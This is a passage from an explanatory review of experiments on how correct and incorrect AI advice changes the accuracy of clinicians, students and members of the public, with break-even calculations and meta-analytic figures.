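The experiment also cannot show net harm, because nobody measured how accurate the participants would have been alone. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the percentages in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced participants and 71% for the very experienced. If the inexperienced participants reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong on only one in 20 mammograms, they would be right about 77% of the time. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, that the error rate in the experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

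Sánchez also describes a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they found a median of 71% alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time. Like the students in the flight simulator, they missed things because the machine did not flag them. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can mislead, because the errors have several causes and training or new procedures address only some of them.

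This is direct evidence of harm on cases the AI got wrong, though from only ten readers. It isn't evidence of net harm, because the researchers deliberately included more AI errors in the test set than readers would meet in practice. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading.

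Wrong machine readings have affected real patients too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. Some of those clinicians might have misread the trace on their own, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors the machine caused.

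### Trials with an unaided baseline

According to McKnight's Senior Living, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the cases came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were alone. A standard AI model raised accuracy, but a systematically biased one lowered it. This baseline makes the study stronger evidence of harm than the mammogram experiment, although the net effect in a hospital would depend on how many patients the bias affected.

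Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, found a similar pattern among 223 physicians and nurses, who made 1,338 judgements about photographs of wounds. According to Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times more likely. The tenfold figure is presumably an odds ratio, since accuracy that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold. An earlier report from Kücking's group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), says that participants judged six images alone, to provide the baseline, before they judged any with AI. The researchers told them to expect recommendations but not that some could be wrong, so people who know that an AI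 makes mistakes might do better.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, chose an AI that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on hospital images. It correctly judged only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. The researchers gave 40 radiographers and 54 students three examinations each and asked whether each showed an abnormality. Participants answered alone, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and again after seeing its diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 52.2% alone to 60.6% after they saw the diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when the AI was wrong, but rose nearly three times as much, from 49.2% to 62.6%, when it was right.

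Participants working alone did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right. Their mistakes therefore overlapped with the AI's less than usual, which gave a weak adviser more chances to help. Over 40% of participants took part on a phone, which may help explain why their unaided accuracy was so close to chance.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians did worse with an AI program than without it, although the program was more accurate than they were. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, read four children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, they had a program that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a decision. The program's suggestion was right in 32 of these 42 decisions. The clinicians were right in 24 of them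 (57.1%), compared with 28 of 42 (66.7%) without the program. A gap of four decisions could easily be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence of net harm. One of the two records that the program misjudged also contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism.

Neither result fits a fixed threshold near 70% reliability. People in one study gained from an AI that was right 57% of the time, while people in the other showed no sign of gaining from one that was right 76% of the time.

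In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and could submit up to three diagnoses in each. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among those submitted in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. Doctors without AI could not use reference sources either, which probably made the baseline lower than in ordinary practice. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

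This experiment also measured how often doctors would have agreed with a wrong AI without seeing its suggestions, which few studies do. The system generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only about half. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 57% of consultations where they could see it and 40% where they could not. So most of the agreement would have happened without the AI, and the remaining difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant.

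Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for instance by crediting effort instead of ability. They worked without AI and with four versions of an AI that was right on 16 of every 20 items. The simplest version showed only the AI's verdict. With it, accuracy on the items the AI got wrong fell from 48% to 34% for tutors and from 46% to 25% for laypeople. Both groups were still slightly more accurate overall, because the verdict helped on the items the AI got right, and there were far more of those.

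The table collects the figures from these studies, using the verdict-only version for the tutors and laypeople.

| Study | Who decided | AI's accuracy | AI-wrong decisions, alone → with AI | All decisions, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking study in Sánchez | Breast-screening readers | Not given | 71% → 39% (missed cancers only) | Not given |
| Rainey and colleagues | Radiographers and students | 57% | 62% → 58% | 52% → 61% |
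| Leroy and colleagues | Clinicians and trainees | 76% | Not given → 40% | 67% → 57% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Family doctors | 62% (main suggestion) | Not given | 62% → 75% (up to three diagnoses) |
| Chen and colleagues | Tutors | 80% | 48% → 34% | 70% → 70% |
| Chen and colleagues | Laypeople | 80% | 46% → 25% | 71% → 74% |

In every row that allows the comparison, professionals were less accurate when the machine's suggestion was wrong than when they worked alone. Their overall accuracy fell in only one row, and that drop could be due to chance.

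In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Both groups had the model, however, so the trial didn't test whether wrong advice is worse than none, and it is left out of the table. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice impaired physicians to a similar extent whether it appeared to come from an AI or from a human expert.

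### Does expertise protect?

Experience usually reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still did far worse than with correct suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. In the radiography study, wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with only 20 residents, also found that more advanced training was strongly protective.

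The contrast was sharpest in the autism study. When the program was wrong, trainees were right in none of their four decisions, while fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. But when the program was right, the trained clinicians were correct only 56% of the time, compared with 68% without it. These counts are tiny, and they may reflect which records each person happened to receive. Still, they illustrate how the scepticism that helps people resist wrong advice may also lead them to resist right advice.

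When the AI was wrong, its verdict lowered the tutors' accuracy by 14 points, compared with 22 for laypeople. When it was right, it raised the tutors' accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 9 for laypeople. For the gains to offset the losses, the AI would have to be right about 76% of the time for the tutors and 71% for the laypeople, so the tutors needed a more accurate AI even though they were harder to mislead. This comparison is weak evidence about deep expertise, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, did no better at the task than the laypeople.

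*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) found a similar pattern among doctors. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, professors of otology rejected its answer in 34% of cases, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior ones. Only 11 of the professors' 26 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. The AI in this study was usually right, and after seeing its answers, clinicians across all levels corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied experts and novices reading medical images, and their title states their conclusion: *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

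The break-even formula also predicts that experts gain less from the same adviser. In the simulated consultations, AI raised accuracy by an estimated 35 points among the doctors who did worst without it. Among those who did best, the estimated change was −3 points, with a margin of error that included a gain. On the easiest quarter of cases, AI lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Both results fit the prediction, but part of the drop on easy cases may come from how the researchers defined them, as cases that unaided doctors had got right in the same experiment. Some of those correct answers were luck, so the unaided doctors would look better on these cases than they really were.

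Knowing about AI isn't enough protection either. All 44 physicians in the language-model trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Can the unaided baseline itself fall?

All these comparisons treat unaided skill as fixed, but people who work with AI for months may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, examined this in colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at procedures that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

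Before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 such procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

If AI caused the drop, later comparisons could hide the harm. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 25% of patients. The AI would appear to help because the unaided rate is now 22.4%, but patients would be worse off than before AI was introduced, when the rate was 28.4%. A hospital that first measured unaided performance after years of AI use would see only the favourable comparison.

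But the study doesn't establish that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or centres to use AI, and other things may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the kinds of patients who came for unassisted procedures. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. The researchers also didn't know how many adenomas each patient had, as they would in a laboratory test with known answers, so doctors who found fewer may have missed more or may have seen patients who had fewer.

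Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less carefully after getting used to a machine that searched with them, or the centres may have organised their work differently. Doctors could quickly correct a lapse of attention by taking more care, but they would need practice to rebuild lost skill. Three months of data from one country aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or show whether the decline lasted. Sánchez's search found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after routine use of AI.

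## What happens when people consult a chatbot that is wrong?

The professionals in these experiments had to commit to a judgement, but someone who asks a chatbot a question at home can usually decide that they don't know the answer. Suspending judgement protects them from acting on a guess. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted to know whether people still do it once a chatbot offers them an answer.

### The loss of "I don't know"

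Their five experiments, with 3,132 people in all, used the same six questions about films. One asked what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*, and another what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". The researchers counted both as suspended judgement, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

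In the first experiment, people with access to AI could send each question to a live model, which failed to respond to about one request in ten. For the later experiments, the researchers collected three of the model's answers to each question and showed people one at random. In the last three experiments, they also paid about half the participants for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and suspending judgement earned nothing.

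| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Suspended judgement, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request (314 people) | No | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b: recorded answers on request (310) | No | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings (812) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the payment (843) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
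| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: as 3, but advice appeared unasked (853) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In every comparison, people with AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". The share of correct answers also fell, by between 11 and 20 percentage points. If the AI had only given wrong answers to people who didn't know the right one, that share would have stayed the same. Some people who would have answered correctly must therefore have given a wrong answer because of the AI.

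Unpaid participants seem to have copied nearly everything. Only two of the chatbot's 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white football kit, matched an answer the researchers accepted. Someone who copied all 18 would have been right about 11% of the time, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

Participants with AI were also far more confident. In the second experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, the average was 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, the average was 76, although they got only 10% right. Participants with AI rarely wrote "I don't know", an answer that presumably comes with low confidence, but this can't explain much of the difference. Even if every "I don't know" in the group without AI had come with zero confidence, that group's other answers would have averaged only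 about 36.

Asking for these ratings may have changed people's behaviour, since they suspended judgement much less often in this experiment than in the first two. The researchers suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing and dropped them from the later experiments, where the rate of suspended judgement without AI rose again to between 32% and 41%.

#### Payment and unrequested advice

Payment made people more careful with the AI. In the second experiment, paid participants asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In the third, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Payment raised accuracy with AI by six or seven points in the second, third and fourth experiments. Without AI, it raised accuracy only in the second.

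None of the three experiments supported the researchers' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know". Where payment did make people say it more often, the increase was similar with and without AI, and AI's effect was about as large with payment as without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less willing, but not less able, to use their own judgement, because a small reward restores some of that judgement. This fits the results, but participants offered the reward may also have looked up the answers elsewhere. The researchers did not record whether anyone used a search engine or another AI.

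In the fourth experiment, participants with AI had no choice about seeing its advice. Suspension fell about as far as it did when people had to ask for advice, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing to seek help. That matters because seeking help is already a step towards accepting it. Unpaid participants' accuracy was lowest in this experiment, at 7%. But the third experiment used different people, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that unrequested advice does more harm.

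### What the extra answers cost

An accuracy score counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, since neither is correct. The loss is larger when measured by the payment rule, which distinguishes between the two.

In the third experiment, paid participants without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and suspended judgement on 41%, which leaves 32% wrong. Their average result was

0.27 × $0.10 − 0.32 × $0.10 = −$0.005 per question

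Those with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and suspended judgement on 8%, which leaves 76% wrong:

0.16 × $0.10 − 0.76 × $0.10 = −$0.06 per question

Over six questions, that is a loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. About 60% of the difference comes from wrong answers that replaced "I don't know", a change the accuracy score doesn't reflect. The rest comes from wrong answers that replaced right ones.

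Under this rule, answering is better than writing "I don't know" only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants without AI were right on 45% of the questions they chose to answer, so they were only slightly too willing to guess, while participants with AI were right on just 17%. On average, both groups would have done better by writing "I don't know" for all six questions.

### Would the same behaviour pay with a better AI?

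The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers chose questions the model gets wrong. When they tried the same questions on newer models in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an accepted answer to five of the six. A participant who copied either model every time would have gained nearly 7 cents per question, compared with a loss of half a cent without AI. Someone used to a chatbot of that quality might reasonably have trusted the one in the experiments too.

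Marcoccia and colleagues reply that their aim was to isolate a behaviour, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. That supports their claim about behaviour, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether suspension falls as far when the AI is usually right. They expect the effect on other subjects too, since any fluent answer should produce it, but all five experiments used the same six questions.

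If people copy every answer from an AI, their accuracy equals the AI's. On questions this hard, the AI would need to be right only a little over 27% of the time for them to match the accuracy of paid participants working alone in the third experiment. To match those participants' earnings, it would need to be right about 47% of the time, because people working alone avoid some losses by declining to answer. If a wrong answer cost five times as much as a right one earned, and people working alone answered as before, the figure would be about 61%. Losing the willingness to say "I don't know" therefore matters most where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

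### An AI that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a chatbot that was right on about half of the questions, so its benefits can be compared with its harms. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer that a little thought will correct. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

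In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. It gave a short explanation in both cases. People opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

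People working alone answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with the chatbot available answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which Shaw and Nave summarise as a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people who had it were about 51% accurate overall, a net gain of roughly five points over people working alone.

The gain was larger than the loss partly because, when the chatbot was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer that many people would have given anyway. It could only hurt those who would otherwise have been right, and they were fewer than half.

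#### Where the harm would outweigh the help

By the method used earlier for the pooled data, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15 cancel out when the chatbot's accuracy is 15/40, or 37.5%. If the overall benefit falls in a straight line as errors become more common, the chatbot would have to be wrong on more than 62.5% of questions before people did better without it.

The calculation assumes that people rely on the chatbot equally however often it errs, which is unlikely. If they noticed frequent errors and consulted it less, the gain and the loss would both shrink, and a very poor chatbot would do less harm than the line predicts. If they also became better at spotting its errors, the chatbot could be less accurate before it did net harm. Participants in the first two experiments had little chance to do either, because they answered only seven questions and nobody told them which answers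 were right.

People might check a chatbot's answers less if it is rarely wrong, so each error would do more damage, but this could not change the overall result much. If the chatbot were wrong one time in ten, the line predicts that people would get 67% of questions right. Even if they failed every question on which it was wrong, they would still get 64% right, compared with the 46% they managed alone.

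#### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. The third paid some participants 20 cents, plus entry into a $20 lottery, for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. In both experiments, everyone had the chatbot for all but one question, which they answered alone as a baseline.

| Group | Alone | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong | With AI, overall | Break-even error rate |
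|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% | about 51% | 64% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 47% | Not given | Not given | 52% | – |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 33% | Not given | Not given | 39% | – |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 63% | 47% |

The break-even rates in the last column come from the unrounded accuracies, which is why the first is 64% and not 62.5%.

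Time pressure lowered accuracy by about 13 or 14 points with or without the chatbot, so the chatbot's overall benefit hardly changed. People who received rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. But they also did much better alone, so they had more correct answers to lose, and a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them overall. The break-even rates of 69% and 47% are rough because each baseline rests on one question per person, but they differ in the direction the acceptance formula predicts for more accurate people.

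The same participants received both the reward and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one made them more selective. They could have learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes, and the reward could have made checking worth the effort.

### "Cognitive surrender" and who resists it

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning, without critically evaluating it. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. They don't think surrender is always irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

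The researchers looked at questions on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People gave its wrong answer in 73% of these cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 20% they rejected it and answered correctly, which counted as offloading. In the other 7% they rejected it but were still wrong.

The 73% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The term describes a mental process, but the measure records only the final answer. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that came to mind most easily, so some people may have reached it on their own before seeing the chatbot give it too. Others may have thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. The fall from 46% to 32% in the first experiment is better evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers.

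Confidence rose in these experiments as well. In the first, people rated their overall confidence at 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although their accuracy rose by only about five points. Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third, where people rated each answer separately, they were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

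Some people avoided the chatbot's errors by hardly using it. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted it once or never, and their accuracy was similar whether it would have given them right or wrong answers. Without a time limit, they got about 52% of questions right. Those who used it more often got 80% right when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. With a chatbot this unreliable, neither habit had a clear advantage, though under time pressure the more frequent users did better, averaging about 42% compared with 34%. These comparisons are only suggestive because participants chose how much to use it.

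People's accuracy followed the chatbot's more closely among those who trusted AI more, and less closely among those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed demanding thought. Trusting people lost more when the chatbot was wrong but also tended to gain more when it was right. The intelligence result may partly reflect ability at the task itself, since people who can solve the problem have a correct answer to compare with the chatbot's.

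### Errors that nobody planted

Both research groups arranged for their AI to be wrong. Two other tests used mistakes the models made on their own. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether 40 real political headlines, half of them false, were likely to be true.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
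|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The chatbot identified false headlines well but recognised very few true ones. The researchers suggest that the true stories may have been too recent to appear in its training data. If so, this kind of fact-checker would fail most often on breaking news.

They then asked 241 people which of the headlines they believed, and asked another 247 the same question with ChatGPT's replies shown under the headlines. Discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones, was 4.5 points lower with the replies (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +0.9). This is at most a hint of net harm, since the difference could easily be due to chance. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, accuracy changes half as much as discernment, so the share of headlines that people judged correctly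 fell by about two percentage points.

The harm was clearer on particular headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines for which it gave an uncertain answer rose by 9 points, so even an uncertain answer can mislead people. However, these are small samples of headlines, and the researchers chose this breakdown after planning the experiment.

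Correct verdicts did little to make up for these losses. The chatbot correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but its replies did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks in a human fact-checker's style raised discernment by 18 points, or about nine points of accuracy. The comparison favours the human-style checks, because they were always correct and also told people whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers also tested them a year later, on different participants.

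Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's reply to each headline. When people chose to look, they were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. This doesn't show that the correct replies misled them, because they may have looked mainly at replies to headlines they already believed, and then disregarded the answer.

#### Medical decisions by the public

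Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied a decision with more at stake. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of a patient with symptoms and asked which health service the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions might be involved. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right service, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they would normally use at home.

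| | Chatbots alone | People with chatbots | Comparison with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% | Control group significantly better |
| Chose the right service | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% | No significant difference |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with chatbots. If a third of the people with chatbots named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the most dangerous conditions.

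The control group also had help. Most of its members used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service. The experiment shows that these chatbots were worse than people's usual sources for identifying conditions and about as good for deciding where to seek care, the decision that would matter most to a patient. It can't show that people would have done better with no source at all. Bean and colleagues go further than these results in a summary on the project's website, which says that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement.

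Incomplete descriptions from users were also part of the problem. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important details in their first message, and only seven of them added more later. Two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one of them, who had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. It told the other, who hadn't mentioned this, to lie down in a dark room.

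When the chatbot named the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but far fewer people included one in their final answer. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

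Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and they expect newer models to score higher on medical tests. It is less certain that the public would benefit, since the models in this experiment already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole case. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, which named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Tests with simulated patients could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

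## How often does AI advice lower accuracy overall?

In experiments, people with AI have on average done better than people without it. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI scored higher than about 74% of people without it.

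The same paper is better known for finding that, across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did worse on average than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

### Why the negative result is easy to misread

The fake hotel review task counts as a loss in this result, even though the advice made people 14 points more accurate. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports both comparisons but opens with the negative one, and quotes Malone, one of the researchers, calling the combination "statistically significantly worse". Malone adds that companies would be drawing the wrong lesson if they paused their efforts to combine people and AI. The paper is also loosely worded where it says that pairs "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", since on average they had beaten the human alone.

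In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. Because the loss in decision tasks is relative to the better of the two, it doesn't mean that AI made people worse at decisions.

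The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered more. When the AI was stronger, human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 but better than people alone by 0.74. When people were stronger, pairs did better than people alone by 0.46. An AI weaker than its users therefore helped them on average, which is possible if people can tell good advice from bad.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

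Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that among the newest studies, from 2022 and 2023, the 2024 review found no overall difference between people with AI and whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a second synthesis, limited to generative AI, for which AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35.

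The results for weak advisers are less encouraging in the second synthesis. People gained by a wide margin from an AI that was stronger than they were, but not from a weaker one. This comparison is exploratory and uses only the minority of experiments that tested the AI alone.

Both averages probably make AI look somewhat more helpful than it is. In both syntheses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, as would happen if small experiments with disappointing results often went unpublished. The second synthesis also excluded experiments in which a person or script stood in for the AI, a common way to study the effects of wrong advice. Its average includes improvements in speed and creative quality as well as accuracy.

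AI advice can improve accuracy on average and still reduce it in many experiments. The width of the confidence interval and the number of experiments in the 2024 review imply that results varied around 0.64 with a standard deviation of about 0.55. If they followed a bell curve, about one experiment in eight would fall below zero, meaning that people did worse with AI. Results in the 2026 synthesis varied more, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.9, which puts about one in four below zero. These shares are approximate, because a bell curve may fit the results badly and some experiments land below zero by chance. They also describe the tasks researchers chose to study, which may not resemble the questions people ask an AI in daily life.

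### Gains overall, losses where the AI is wrong

A meta-analysis of overall scores can't show what happened on the items the AI got wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports this for seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of every combination of right and wrong answers.

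| Task | AI's accuracy | AI-wrong decisions, before → after advice | All decisions, before → after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 80% | 73% → 66% | 76% → 77% |
| Heart rhythms on ECGs | 70% | 33% → 29% | 59% → 66% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 78% | 78% → 86% | 79% → 88% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 83% | 57% → 49% | 73% → 78% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 81% | 46% → 39% | 78% → 80% |
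| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 80% | 73% → 63% | 83% → 84% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 73% | 52% → 42% | 77% → 80% |

Overall accuracy rose in all seven, but in six of them accuracy fell on the decisions the AI got wrong. The pooled data of Berger and colleagues show the same pattern. In three of the seven, the AI was less accurate than the clinicians it advised, but their overall accuracy still rose.

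The exception, the spinal fracture data set, included only 64 decisions on which the AI was wrong. In 14 of these the clinician had also been wrong at first, but 10 of the 14 ended up correct. Those corrections can't have come from the AI's verdict, so they probably came from a second look at the image. None of the seven data sets had a group that took a second look without AI, so the table may overstate how much the advice helped.

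#### How a flat average can hide two large effects

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit overall. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether a model was lying or whether a robot's plan was dangerous. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people. One group worked without assistance. A second saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short justification. A third worked with Google's Gemini, which split questions into smaller parts, suggested answers to most of them and left the rest to the person.

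People answered 62.5% of questions correctly on their own, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. From these figures alone, the assistance might seem to have made little difference.

| Assistance | Accuracy where the model was wrong, alone → assisted | Change where the model was right | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | −0.8 points |
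| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | +2.0 points |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%, so the overall change with candidate answers was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

The help and the harm each changed accuracy by about five points, so they nearly cancelled out. By the L/(G+L) method, Sonnet needed to be right about 69% of the time for people to break even, and it was right slightly less often than that. Gemini needed only about 56% and was right 63% of the time. The researchers excluded tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in screening, so the models erred more often than they would on a typical sample of questions. If the help and harm per question stayed the same, a model that was right 90% of the time would have raised accuracy by five points with the candidate answers and by nine with the subtasks.

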